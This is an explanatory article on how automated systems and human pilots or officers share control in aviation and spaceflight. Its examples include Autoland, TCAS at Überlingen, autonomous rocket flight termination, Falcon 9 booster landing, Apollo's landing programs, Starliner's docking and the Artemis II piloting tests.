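Autoland broadcasts a Mayday on the last frequency the pilot selected and on the emergency frequency. It then waits 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic, before announcing the airport, the runway and the minutes left until landing. It selects an airport by weather, wind and runway length, giving priority to those with a control tower. Passengers can follow the route on a map and press a button to talk to controllers. After touchdown, the plane brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down its engines so that rescuers can approach.

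Autoland sends messages to controllers but cannot follow their instructions, including requests to change its route. It cannot detect other aircraft, a closed runway or vehicles on the runway, and it may land in the opposite direction to other aircraft. If it loses the GPS signal, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns. These would be serious defects in an ordinary autopilot, but without Autoland there would usually be nobody to fly the plane. Controllers and other pilots can make up for most of these defects by keeping its path clear.

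Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, in a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200. The plane took off from Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers, and rapidly lost cabin pressure. Autoland activated by itself. Both pilots stayed conscious, put on oxygen masks and decided to leave it engaged. Daleo's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* explains that they chose to monitor it because of the complex flying conditions. Autoland's radio announcements reported that the pilot was incapacitated, so early news reports said that a pilot had passed out. heise's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* later corrected its own account. The plane landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, at 2:19 p.m., and nobody was hurt.

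If the emergency descent mode triggered Autoland, as the loss of pressure suggests, the pilots presumably did not respond to its check, perhaps because they were busy with their masks. Autoland cannot tell an unconscious pilot from a busy one, so it announced the wrong diagnosis. This did little harm, since controllers would have cleared a path for the plane in either case. The landing showed that Autoland can handle a real emergency from activation to touchdown. But two capable pilots were watching and could have taken over, so this was an easier test than the emergency Garmin designed the system for.

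### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, uses radio signals between aircraft to estimate how soon another aircraft will reach its closest point. A traffic advisory first warns the pilots to look out for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory orders them to climb or descend, and the TCAS units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one goes up and the other down. LeClair and colleagues report that these orders come 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and that designers allow the pilot about five seconds to respond.

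Suppose two airliners are at the same height and 25 seconds from colliding. Both crews take five seconds to respond, then one climbs and the other descends at 1,500 feet per minute. In the remaining 20 seconds each moves 500 feet, so they pass 1,000 feet apart. If both descend at that rate, they stay at the same height and collide.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154 with 69 people aboard, most of them children, and a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and instructed the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's automatic collision-avoidance system (TCAS) commanded a climb and the 757's commanded a descent. The 757's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction but kept descending, and the controller repeated his instruction. The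 aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people aboard the two aircraft.

The controller did not know what TCAS had ordered, because its orders did not appear on his screen. He was also covering two workstations alone, and maintenance work had disabled part of the radar system's collision warning. If both crews had followed TCAS, the planes would have missed each other. They would probably also have missed if the 757 had ignored TCAS and stayed at 36,000 feet, since the Tupolev had already descended more than 1,000 feet. The planes collided because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller. International rules had not made it clear enough which should take priority, although the same conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan in 2001.

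In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions that would change its path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Giving priority to TCAS makes sense because the two units have coordinated the aircraft's manoeuvres, which the controller cannot see. Engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse an advisory when one aircraft is not complying.

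The rule gives TCAS priority over the controller, but the pilots still have to carry out its instructions. Some newer airliners let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre instead. LeClair and colleagues cite 2014 European standards for this as a precedent for connecting ground collision avoidance to autopilots in light aircraft.

### Acting too early or too late

TCAS has to give its orders early because pilots need time to respond. Auto GCAS can wait longer because it moves the controls itself, so it interrupts fewer pilots who were about to pull up anyway. But waiting leaves less room for errors in the terrain map or the predicted path.

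Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet makes 1,000 steep descents toward high ground in a year. The pilot pulls up in time in 990 of them and would crash without help in the other 10.

| | Acts six seconds before the last chance | Acts one second before |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Unneeded activations | 300 | 10 |
| Share of activations that were needed | 3% | 47% |

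The early system prevents slightly more crashes than the late one if pilots always leave it on. If its false alarms annoy pilots so much that they leave it on only half the time, it prevents about five crashes instead of ten. It would have to be on more than 90% of the time to prevent more crashes than the late system, assuming that pilots never switch off the late one.

In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research which found that pilots quickly tuned out or disabled ground warnings because so many were false. They evaluated NASA software for light aircraft. In simulations of more than 60,000 flight conditions, the software protected the aircraft 98.45% of the time. They then ran it on tracking data from more than 8,000 real Cessna 172 flights near Los Angeles and found that 34% of the flights would have had at least one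 unnecessary activation.

Most of the false activations came near airports, where pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. The software already ignored threats in a rectangle around each runway, which had cut activations in one month's data from 3,482 to 1,819, or about two per flight hour. Some of those remaining may have been artefacts of the tracking data, which sometimes gave the wrong altitude and did not include the aircraft's bank angle, so the researchers had to estimate it. But in their simulations the software usually acted with plenty of room to spare, so it probably does intervene too early.

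The F-16 system did much better in its flight tests. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* quotes a Lockheed engineer who saw the jet kick up dirt from the desert floor without setting off a false recovery. A light aircraft has a harder task because it cannot pull 5 g. One remedy is to let the computer also consider turning left or right around a hill, so that it does not have to act as soon as climbing over the hill becomes difficult. LeClair and colleagues found in 61 hours of test flights that a system with several escape routes may need much less g than engineers had thought.

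They also suggest judging such a system by its risk ratio, a measure that regulators already use for TCAS:

R = (N + U + I)/W

W is the number of collisions that would happen without the system. N is the number that happen in conditions it does not cover, such as landing. U is the number it tries but fails to prevent, and I is the number it causes. If R is below 1, the system prevents more collisions than it causes. In the illustrative example, the late system's ratio is 1/10, or 0.1. If it also caused two crashes a year, the ratio would rise to 0.3. That would still be a large improvement, but the people in those two crashes would have been safe without the system.

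The risk ratio counts a crash that the system causes the same as one it fails to prevent, but LeClair and colleagues propose failure limits that are 10 to 100 times stricter for causing harm than for failing to prevent it. Under their limits, a system could fail to clear the terrain up to once per 1,000 flight hours, but could create a danger of collision at most once per 10,000 hours near airports and once per 100,000 hours in cruise.

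## Letting a rocket decide to destroy itself

Auto GCAS and TCAS protect the people aboard an aircraft, while a rocket's flight termination system protects people on the ground by ending powered flight, usually with explosives. For decades an officer watching a screen decided when to trigger it. On many rockets an onboard computer now decides, using rules that people approved before launch.

### The officer at the console

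A safety officer needs to know where a failing rocket would come down, which can be a long way from where it is. The instantaneous impact point is the spot it would hit if its engines stopped at that moment. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, this point lies ahead of the rocket by a distance of

d = v_x × (v_y + √(v_y² + 2gh))/g

Here h is the rocket's height, v_x its horizontal speed, v_y its upward speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. A rocket 30 km up, with both speeds at 1,000 metres per second, would stay in the air for another 230 seconds and land 230 km away. If its engines accelerated it sideways toward a coast at 30 metres per second squared, each second of thrust would move the impact point about 7 km closer.

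The FAA's *Flight Abort Hazard Control Strategy* diagrams the older arrangement. Radar, satellite navigation and the rocket's own guidance data feed a display that shows the officer the impact point on a map marked with destruct lines. If the point crosses a line, the officer sends a radio command to a receiver on the rocket, and the receiver fires the charges.

Every step in this process takes time. According to the National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000), computers needed several seconds of radar data to work out a steady velocity, so a sudden turn showed up late. Guidance data from the rocket could reveal some failures three or four seconds sooner, but it could also be wrong. During a missile test in March 1990, it indicated a safe flight while the impact point was rapidly moving off course. The ranges therefore required two independent tracking sources.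 A flight could continue if one source dropped out, but losing both was reason enough to destroy a rocket, even one that seemed to be flying perfectly. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* puts the total time to act at three to five seconds, with about 2.5 seconds to read the data and decide.

From 1988 to November 1999, officers at the two main US ranges sent 22 destruct commands in 604 launches, many of them missile tests. The National Research Council judged the safety record excellent, but noted that the commands were often unnecessary because the rocket had exploded or broken up before the officer could react.

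### Moving the decision onto the rocket

NASA and the US military developed a box, weighing less than three pounds, that does the officer's job from inside the rocket. As NASA's *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)* describes it, redundant processors take position and velocity from several satellite navigation and inertial sensors and check them against rules loaded before the flight. Simpson, in *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, an earlier NASA presentation, gives four main kinds of rule:

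| Rule | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Whether a measured value has passed its limit |
| Boundary | Whether the rocket or its impact point has left a corridor or entered a forbidden zone |
| Gate | Whether the rocket or its impact point has crossed a set line, or is ahead of or behind a moving one |
| Green time | How long the rocket can safely fly without valid tracking data |

Green time is how long a rocket can safely fly without tracking data, given how fast its impact point could move. If the impact point is 70 km from the nearest destruct line and could approach it at up to 7 km per second, the green time is ten seconds. Breaking a rule doesn't always end the flight, because one rule can depend on another. In Simpson's design, the processors vote on whether to arm and fire the charges, and the charges fire if the vote is tied.

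Engineers first tested the system in a van in 2005, with a speed limit as one of its rules, and then in a light aircraft and on a small research rocket. In March 2007 it flew on SpaceX's Falcon 1, but it could not destroy the rocket. NASA's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* reports that weak satellite signals led one processor to register the first stage's burnout and the second stage's ignition incorrectly. A setup error also made the software time its moving gate from that ignition instead of from launch. The two processors issued destruct commands at different times. Faster computing would not have fixed the signal problem or the setup error.

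Later rockets carried the system in shadow mode, in which the computer evaluates its rules but the officer keeps control. Rocket Lab's Electron had made four such flights by 2019. Shadow flights are good for finding false alarms but less good for testing whether the system would catch a real failure, since most of the rockets fly normally.

The first launch to rely on the onboard system was a Falcon 9 on 19 February 2017, General Jay Raymond, then head of Air Force Space Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Gifford's *New automated system ensures launch safety* reports that ground transmitters cannot end the flight on such launches. The range's safety staff still write the rules. The change shifts their work to before the launch, the range's chief engineer said in Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*.

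NASA estimates that removing the officer gains three to five seconds. In the example above, the impact point would move 21 to 35 km in that time, so the range could allow the rocket that much more room before destroying it. Ranges also save money on radars and transmitters, and companies can launch from places without them. A computer on each vehicle makes it easier to watch several at once, such as the two side boosters of a Falcon Heavy returning to land together.

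### Expected casualties

How much danger to the public is acceptable is a question for regulators, and they answer it with a number. A launch's expected casualties are the average number of people it would kill or seriously injure if it took place many times under the same conditions. For a single town and a single kind of failure,

E = P_f × P_t × A × D

P_f is the probability that the rocket fails, and P_t is the chance that its debris then reaches the town. A is the casualty area, the ground on which the debris would hurt anyone standing there, and D is the number of people per unit of area. Suppose the rocket fails once in 100 launches, debris reaches the town in one failure out of ten, the casualty area is 100 square metres and the town has 1,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.001 per square metre. Then

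E = 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.0001

or one casualty in 10,000 launches. A real analysis adds up many such terms, for every stage of flight and every populated area.

The current US limit for the public is also 0.0001 per launch, according to eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements*, so this launch would just pass if it endangered nobody else. A second limit caps the risk to any one person at one in a million. If the town covers 10 square kilometres, each of its 10,000 residents faces a risk of one in 100 million, far below that limit.

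An average can hide a rare disaster, so regulators also consider what happens once the rocket has failed. In the example, each failure causes 0.1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.01 casualties on average, which is ten times the threshold of 0.001. Above that threshold, an operator must either be able to end the flight or show that the vehicle is reliable enough. Below it, the operator may not need a termination system, and Larson, Ricketson and Wilde (2021) confirm in *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development* that the FAA no longer requires one for every mission. NASA designed its unit to work at least 999 times in 1,000. If it always kept debris away from the town when it worked, it would cut the expected casualties from 0.0001 to 0.0000001.

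An operator that relies on ending the flight to protect the public must do so when valid data show that the rocket has crossed a safety limit, or when tracking data is invalid and the rocket could cross one if it kept flying. The limits must allow for the delay between the rocket breaking a rule and the flight ending. They must also prevent the rocket from being destroyed where this would endanger the public more than letting it continue, such as when debris would fall on a city the rocket is about to pass.

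The section on ending a flight does not specify whether a person or a computer must make the decision. The launch sites may be stricter, since Mobility Engineering reports that US federal ranges require an autonomous unit from 2025. All US commercial launch licensing has come under this one set of regulations since March 2026 (FAA, 2026). On 5 November the FAA proposed changing them again. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* explains that one proposal would let operators switch off the ability to end a flight during some phases and back on later, and another would clarify when they must use it. The public can comment until 9 December (*Cleared For Takeoff*, 2026).

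The limit applies to each launch, however many there are. The FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035. If every one reached the limit, together they would kill or seriously injure about one member of the public a year.

### Starship's slow breakup

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket for the first time from Boca Chica, Texas. The foundation of the launch pad failed during lift-off, and the rocket later strayed from its path. In a letter to SpaceX, the FAA (2023) wrote that the autonomous system issued a destruct command and that the vehicle broke up only after an "unexpected delay". The charges fired, but Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the rocket took nearly a minute to break up (Fortune, 2023).

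Fortune described the delay as one in the command itself, but the FAA's letter, which is the better source, places it after the command. This matters because an officer might have acted sooner than a slow computer, but would have fired the same charges into the same tanks. A delay of nearly a minute is also more than ten times the time the range gains by removing the officer, and it would undermine any destruct line drawn on the assumption that the rocket breaks up at once.

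SpaceX's investigation listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the autonomous system. SpaceNews reported that the company said it had made the system more reliable. SpaceX had to carry out the actions that affected public safety before the FAA would let Starship fly again.

### A healthy rocket destroyed

The opposite mistake happened to Kairos, a small rocket built by the Japanese company Space One, on 5 March 2026. It was carrying five satellites and flying normally when it blew itself up 68.8 seconds after lift-off, at a height of about 29 km. Mynavi News' *カイロスロケット3号機の失敗原因が判明、静電気対策とリセット機能の不備か* (2026) gives the company's explanation. Kairos has two copies of its safety system. Static electricity built up before launch probably caused electrical noise in a communication line in one copy, and the software there reset itself. The reset was a planned response,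 but the system registered it as a failure of that copy and triggered the destruction before the software could restart.

Space One had designed Kairos to end the flight as soon as either copy failed, because if the second failed too, nothing could stop the rocket. In the example of the town, this rule would add very little safety. If one copy has failed and the other has a one in ten chance of failing as well, flying on adds 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 expected casualties, a tenth of the US limit, while ending the flight certainly destroys the rocket. The case for stopping is stronger if the first fault could be a symptom of something wrong with the whole rocket, since the chance of failure is then much higher than one in 100. The US regulations take a middle course, in which the operator of a rocket nearing conditions that could disable its termination system must end the flight only if flying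 on could also cross a safety limit.

Mynavi News' *3度目の挑戦も成功ならず、自律飛行安全システムに問題発生の可能性* adds that the previous Kairos carried an identical safety system. That rocket veered far from its proper attitude after 86 seconds, yet flew on long enough to ignite its second stage. On the next flight, the system destroyed a rocket that was not failing. Letting a failing rocket fly on can make sense, because a rocket out of control over empty sea may threaten nobody. For the next flight, Space One is removing the static, making the electronics more resistant to noise and changing the software so that a reset no longer ends the flight.

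### When people are aboard

When a rocket carries only satellites, destroying it needlessly costs money. The Space Shuttle carried astronauts as well as destruct charges, and because it had no escape rocket, a destruct command would probably have killed them. Bob Cabana, who flew on four shuttle missions and later directed the Kennedy Space Center, told Spaceflight Now that astronauts used to visit the officers who would push the button and show them pictures of their children. Cabana was joking about the relationship, but the visits make sense only if a person might hesitate when a computer would not. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, an officer destroyed its two solid-fuel boosters, which were still flying, but by then waiting could not have saved the crew.

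Counting lives can favour letting a failing crewed rocket fly on. Suppose a failing shuttle carries seven people, who have a chance s of surviving if it flies on. Destroying it causes 7s more crew deaths on average. In the town example, letting it fly on causes 0.01 casualties on average. The two are equal when s is about 0.0014, or one in 700, so by this count the officer should hold back if the crew's chance is better than that. But a rocket that lands whole, with its propellant, can devastate a far larger area. With a casualty area of 100,000 square metres instead of 100, flying on would cause ten casualties on average, and the officer should destroy the rocket even if the crew would otherwise certainly live.

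The US safety criteria involve no such weighing. They limit the risk to the public, neighbouring workers, aircraft and critical assets such as important satellites, but set no figure for the crew. The best defence of putting the public first is that astronauts choose to board a rocket, while people in a town under its path have usually not agreed to any risk. That justifies giving the public extra weight, though hardly unlimited weight. The regulations make some allowance for the rocket's purpose. A rocket that can no longer complete a "useful mission" must stop before it adds to the risk on the ground, but one that still can may continue within its limits, so people on the ground may bear some risk for the sake of a satellite.

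A better solution is to get the crew out first. Under the FAA's definition, a flight safety system can stop the engines so that the vehicle can land or abort safely, without destroying anything. On a liquid-fuelled rocket with an escape capsule, the computer could shut down the engines, fire the capsule's escape rocket and destroy the booster a few seconds later. A capsule accelerating away at 40 metres per second squared would be 180 metres clear after three seconds. The wait adds little risk to the public, because the impact point stops advancing once the engines are off. Solid-fuel boosters like the shuttle's cannot shut down on command, so the impact point would have kept moving during the wait.

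The main worry then is a false alarm. When Falcon 9 first used the autonomous system, NASA had not yet certified it for crewed flights, and planned to do so only if engineers were satisfied that it would not issue a destruct command by mistake. Both NASA presentations also list a more cautious option, in which the box serves as a "crew advisory system" that checks the same rules but leaves the decision to people. This protects the crew from a fault like the one on Kairos, but it brings back the human delay. It suits the decision to escape better than the decision to destroy, because a crew can sensibly judge whether to leave a failing rocket but is poorly placed to weigh its own lives against those of strangers, especially in a few seconds.

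### What an officer could still add

Cabana thought that a well-made automatic system would be safer than a person. As a rocket nears the edge of its corridor, an officer may destroy it while its guidance is already steering it back. A computer can recheck the path fast enough to detect the correction and wait. Mobility Engineering makes a similar point, that a person with 2.5 seconds to respond may destroy a rocket unnecessarily. An officer therefore adds little in a fast failure, because the officer's judgment comes later than the computer's.

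Mynavi News suggests that a person might have let the first Kairos rocket continue its 2024 flight, and that it might then have succeeded. A person could also have helped the third, which was on course when one copy of its safety system stopped responding. But they could have used the fact that it was on course only if the computer had waited before destroying the rocket, and it did not wait even for its own software to restart.

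Some failures do leave time for a person to intervene. A rocket that loses one of its redundant channels while its impact point is far out at sea may have a green time of 20 or 30 seconds, enough for an officer with independent tracking to confirm that it is on course and let it fly on. But the range would then need the radars and radio links that the autonomous system was meant to replace, and the link used to cancel a destruct command could fail or cancel a command that should have been carried out.

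The other way to use an officer's judgement is to write it into the rules in advance, when there is time to argue about it. Simpson wrote that the software needs to "emulate a Range Safety officer's mind", and that nobody had yet written requirements for that. An experienced officer might have pointed out that equipment sometimes stops working for a moment and then restarts. Space One's deputy head, Nobuhiro Sekino, admitted that the company had not fully tested the timing between the restart and the decision to destroy the rocket.

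## Automatic flight and manual piloting in spacecraft

Computers steer almost every rocket into orbit and land the boosters that return. Astronauts have kept some of the slower work, such as choosing where to land on the Moon. When they fly by hand, a computer usually still converts their stick movements into thruster firings, much as in a fly-by-wire airliner.

### The climb to orbit

A tall rocket in the lower atmosphere tends to turn sideways, because on most designs the air pushes hardest ahead of the centre of mass. Computers keep it straight by swivelling the engines many times a second. An uncorrected rocket could turn far enough to break up in the few seconds that a safety officer needed to react. The rocket must also follow a path that leaves enough propellant to reach orbit, and nobody can judge that path by sight.

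Acceleration makes it harder for a crew to help fly a spacecraft. Orion, the capsule that took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, has a cursor control for its displays because the forces of launch and re-entry can keep the crew from reaching the screens, according to NASA. Orion makes its large engine burns in space automatically.

### Landing a Falcon 9 booster

A Falcon 9's first stage, or booster, separates from the rest of the rocket a few minutes after launch and then lands. Blackmore (2017), in *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets*, explains how SpaceX lands it. When the booster returns to the launch site, an engine burn sends it back toward the coast. Fins then steer it through the atmosphere, where winds push it off course and it slows at up to six times Earth's gravity. A last burn has to stop it and move it sideways onto its target. At least 99% of landings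 must fall within the landing zone, which requires an accuracy of about 10 metres on a ship or 30 metres at Cape Canaveral.

The booster has to reach zero speed at exactly zero height. If it slows at a constant rate a from a speed v, it needs a height of

h = v²/(2a)

Suppose a booster is falling at a steady 200 metres per second and its engine slows it by 20 metres per second every second. It needs ten seconds and 1,000 metres to stop. If the engine starts a tenth of a second late, only 980 metres remain, and the booster hits the ground at about 28 metres per second, or 100 km/h.

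If the engine starts a tenth of a second early, the booster stops 20 metres up. It cannot hover there, because even one engine at its lowest setting pushes harder than the nearly empty booster weighs. The booster starts to climb again, and the only option is to cut the engine and let it fall. It hits the ground at about 20 metres per second.

A helicopter pilot can hover above the ground, look around and settle gently. A person landing a booster could do the same if its engine could hover, but holding up a 35-tonne booster would burn about 125 kg of propellant a second, assuming the efficiency of a typical kerosene engine. Without the ability to hover, a person would have to get the timing right from the start. If they took a fifth of a second to react, the booster would fall 40 metres in that time.

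The computer can make up for a late start by increasing thrust, provided it does so soon. In the example, it can correct the tenth-of-a-second delay immediately by slowing the booster at 20.4 metres per second squared instead of 20. If it made the correction after five seconds, it would need 21.7, and after eight seconds 40, which may be more than the engine can deliver. The computer therefore measures the booster's position and speed and recalculates the path repeatedly during the descent.

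Each time, it looks for the path that uses the least propellant. A simplified version of the problem is to minimise

∫ |F(t)| dt

from now until touchdown, where F is the engine's thrust. Propellant use is proportional to this total. The path must end with the booster at the target and at rest, and at every moment the thrust must stay between the engine's minimum and maximum. In a model of a Falcon 9 landing, Dragan and Botez also limit how far the engine can swivel and how quickly its thrust can change. The booster must finish upright and must not come in at too shallow an angle.

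Computers can solve such problems quickly and reliably if the problems are convex, which means that blending any two permitted solutions gives another permitted solution. The engine's minimum thrust makes the problem non-convex. An equal blend of full thrust to the left and full thrust to the right is no thrust at all, which a running engine cannot produce. Researchers working on Mars landings treated the amount of thrust as a separate variable, which gave them an easier, convex problem. They proved that, under suitable conditions, the best solution to this easier problem also respects the engine's minimum.

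That gave them a guarantee of finding the best path in time. Earth's atmosphere is about 100 times as dense as that of Mars, so a booster's computer also has to plan for strong forces from the air. SpaceX generates custom flight code to do this, which must find a path in a fraction of a second. The booster crashes if the code finds no path in time, and it may run out of propellant and crash if the path is wasteful.

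People can still decide whether the landing should go ahead. When SpaceX first tried to catch a Starship booster with its launch tower, in October 2024, the flight director had to send a command before the booster finished its burn back toward the coast. Without that command, the booster would have come down in the sea. It made sense to give this decision to a person, who had minutes to check that the tower was ready and did not have to steer.

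### Apollo's landing programs

The Apollo lunar module could hover in the Moon's weak gravity, which gave its crew some time to choose a landing place. Its guidance computer had about 4 kilobytes of working memory. Ragsdale's *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned* describes how the computer flew the early part of the descent. Program P63 slowed the lander from orbital speed, and P64 then tipped it more upright so that the crew could see the ground ahead.

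During P64, the computer displayed an angle showing where it was heading. The second astronaut read the number aloud, and the commander looked along a scale etched on the window to find the spot. If it looked bad, the commander could tilt the stick to move the target, and the computer would fly there. For the final descent, the designers offered three programs:

| Program | Who tilted the lander to move it sideways | Who controlled the engine's thrust | What happened to it |
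|---|---|---|---|
| P65 | Computer | Computer, descending at 3 feet per second | Never used for a landing |
| P66 | Commander | Computer, at a descent rate the commander chose | Used for all six landings |
| P67 | Commander | Commander | Abandoned before Apollo 11 |

In P66, each click of a switch changed the descent rate by one foot per second, and the computer worked out the thrust. In P67, the commander had to control the thrust as well, and simulations showed that this was too much work.

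The two jobs interfere with each other. To hold a steady descent while tilted at an angle θ, a lander of mass m needs a thrust of

F = m·g/cos θ

where g is the Moon's gravity. The sideways acceleration is then g × tan θ. A 10° tilt takes about ten seconds to cancel a sideways drift of 3 metres per second on the Moon, compared with less than two seconds on Earth. Pilots in a hurry therefore have to tilt further, and at 30° the engine needs 15% more thrust than when the lander is upright. The right thrust also keeps falling as the lander burns propellant and gets lighter. P66 made these adjustments automatically and left the commander free to look for somewhere to land.

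### Armstrong's landing

On 20 July 1969, Apollo 11's lander was heading for a steep-walled crater 620 feet across, surrounded by boulders the size of cars. At 1,000 feet it was still moving forward at about 100 feet per second. Neil Armstrong took manual control of the lander's tilt at 700 feet and flew across the crater. At 400 feet, he clicked the descent switch, which started the landing program P66. The lander touched down with about 40 seconds of propellant left, 20 seconds before it would have had to abort.

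During this landing, which people often call manual, Armstrong used the stick to set how fast the lander rotated, and the computer chose which of the 16 thrusters to fire. When he let the stick return to the centre, the computer held the lander's attitude. It also ran the main engine throughout. Eppler (2019), in *Human Lunar Landing Experience On Project Apollo*, lists a mode in which the stick fired the thrusters without the guidance computer and calls it essentially "hand flying". According to Ragsdale, nobody used that mode during a landing.

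In *Digital Apollo*, a history of how the Apollo programme divided work between people and machines, Mindell treats the lunar landing as a joint effort by the astronauts, the computer and the engineers who programmed it. One of his sources is a 1966 design report by Allan Klumpp of MIT, who described the system in the title as both "manually retargeted" and "automatic". Eppler, who recommends Mindell's book, lists both "the flight crew did all the flying" and "the computer was flying" as common misconceptions about Apollo.

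Ragsdale argues that Apollo 11 would probably have crashed if Armstrong had left P65 to land it, because the computer's estimate of its position was off by about four miles. That may be too strong. Landing in the wrong place would not have harmed the lander if the ground had been smooth, and the landing radar had already corrected the computer's estimate of its speed. The danger was that the computer could not detect boulders. Armstrong could also have moved the target during P64 and let the computer land, but someone would still have had to look out of the window and choose a better spot.

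Manual flying may have contributed to the navigation error. Before the descent, Armstrong fired thrusters to test the controls and look at landmarks. The program that measured such pushes was not running, so the computer did not account for them. Ragsdale considers this a better explanation than the two usual ones, uneven lunar gravity and a puff of air when the spacecraft separated. During the descent, the computer sounded alarms because radar data had overloaded it. The alarms distracted the crew but did not affect the automatic guidance.

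All the later Apollo commanders also chose P66, although none of them had a large navigation error. Their choice is evidence of what pilots preferred, but not that the automatic landing would have failed. Shuttle commanders had the same preference, and in 135 flights none used the automatic landing system all the way to the runway. On the third flight, the system flew the shuttle down to about 125 feet before the crew took over, and the switch set off a severe oscillation in which the pilot's corrections kept overshooting. A person who takes over that late has almost no time to get used to how the vehicle responds.

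### Starliner's docking

Boeing intended its Starliner capsule to dock with the International Space Station automatically. On its first flight with a crew, in June 2024, fault-detection software shut off five of its small manoeuvring thrusters during the approach. In *Starliner's flight to the space station was far wilder*, the commander, Butch Wilmore, told Berger that he took manual control about 260 metres from the station, after two thrusters had shut off.

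| What happened | Thrusters off | What the crew could do |
|---|---|---|
| Two shut off before Wilmore took over | 2 | Move and turn in every direction, and afford to lose one more |
| A third shut off | 3 | Still move and turn, but sluggishly and with no margin |
| A fourth shut off | 4 | No longer move forward |
| Controllers recovered two | 2 | Move and turn in every direction again |
| A fifth shut off | 3 | Still move and turn, with no margin |
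| Controllers recovered two more | 1 | Return control to the automatic system, which docked |

The flight rules required Starliner to leave once it had lost too many thrusters. Controllers in Houston waived the rule because the capsule needed the same thrusters to get home. To restart the thrusters, the controllers had to override the flight computer and fire them remotely, so Wilmore had to stop steering. He waited until the capsule seemed stable enough, then called "Hands off." The crew also had to keep the capsule pointed at the station because its vision system used the station for reference. Suni Williams, the other astronaut, worried that the system would abort the docking by itself if they drifted too far.

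NASA released its investigators' report in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes their finding that Starliner could not dock until some of its thrusters were working again. The investigators praised the decision to stay near the station, because backing away for another attempt or going straight home could have worsened the thruster problems and increased the risk to the crew's lives. Software that strictly enforced the original rule would have sent the crew away from the station with failing thrusters.

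Nobody can know whether an immediate return would have killed them. Starliner landed safely without a crew that September, but only after months of tests, and one of the crew module's thrusters failed on the way down. The investigators concluded that a crew would have died if the one remaining backup for that thruster had failed too. That makes Wilmore's doubts about getting home look reasonable.

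Manual piloting "did not specifically contribute" to the shutdowns, according to findings reproduced in SpaceQ (2026). The investigators thought the most probable causes were oxidiser turning partly to vapour and Teflon parts bulging inside the valves, so that too little oxidiser got through. The flight software also contributed by firing the thrusters frequently. Aerospace America reported that the root cause was still unknown when the report came out.

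Two thrusters had already shut off under automatic control, which fits the finding about Wilmore. But three more shut off during the manual flying, and the order of events alone could not rule out a connection. Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024) describes a test that put a new thruster through more than 1,000 pulses, including simulated manual flying. Software decided which thrusters to fire in response to the pilot's commands, so the pilot and the automatic system were wearing out the same hardware.

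The finding is about what shut the thrusters off, not how much Wilmore's flying helped. Wilmore kept the capsule near the station while controllers worked on the problem, but he could not restore forward movement by steering. The controllers could, but they needed a stable capsule and a working radio link. After the second recovery, Wilmore hesitated to return control to the automatic system because he feared he might not get it back. The system docked the capsule without trouble, with only one thruster still off.

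The fault-detection software was also partly at fault. It shuts off weak thrusters, which makes sense while others can do their work. But once the capsule cannot move forward, a weak thruster may be better than none, and four of the five that the software shut off worked when controllers fired them again. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although nobody was hurt and the crew regained control before docking.

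### Artemis II

Artemis II was the first Orion flight with astronauts aboard, and NASA used it to test how well they could fly the capsule by hand. The first test began about three hours after launch on 1 April 2026. For about 70 minutes, the crew approached and backed away from their rocket's detached upper stage, NASA reported. A target about two feet wide on the stage helped them judge small movements. Victor Glover, the pilot, told mission control that Orion was a "nice vehicle", according to Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors*. An automatic burn then moved Orion safely away from the stage.

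On 4 April, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen took turns flying Orion for 41 minutes in two thruster modes. One mode controls movement along all three axes and rotation around them. The other controls three of these six motions and can save propellant, as Starlust's *Artemis II astronauts Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen complete manual piloting demo* (2026) explains. Glover and the commander, Reid Wiseman, were due to repeat the exercise on 8 April. Starlust's *Artemis II mission update* reports that NASA cancelled this third test to make time to check the propulsion system, where pressure had risen unexpectedly in an oxygen line, because turning the capsule would have disturbed the measurements.

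Together, the two completed tests took less than two hours of a flight lasting about ten days. As in Apollo, the astronauts' hand controllers send commands to software that selects which of 24 thrusters to fire. Engineers wanted to compare the real capsule with their simulators and improve the controls before later crews dock with a lunar lander. Wiseman also wanted astronauts to be able to "jump on the controls" if something went wrong.

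The tests are good evidence that Orion handles well when its thrusters work, but weaker evidence of how it would handle in an emergency like Starliner's, when the pilot had to fly a capsule that no longer responded as it had the day before. Orion has backup switches for flying if a hand controller or display fails, but these would not help if the thrusters stopped working.

### SpaceShipTwo

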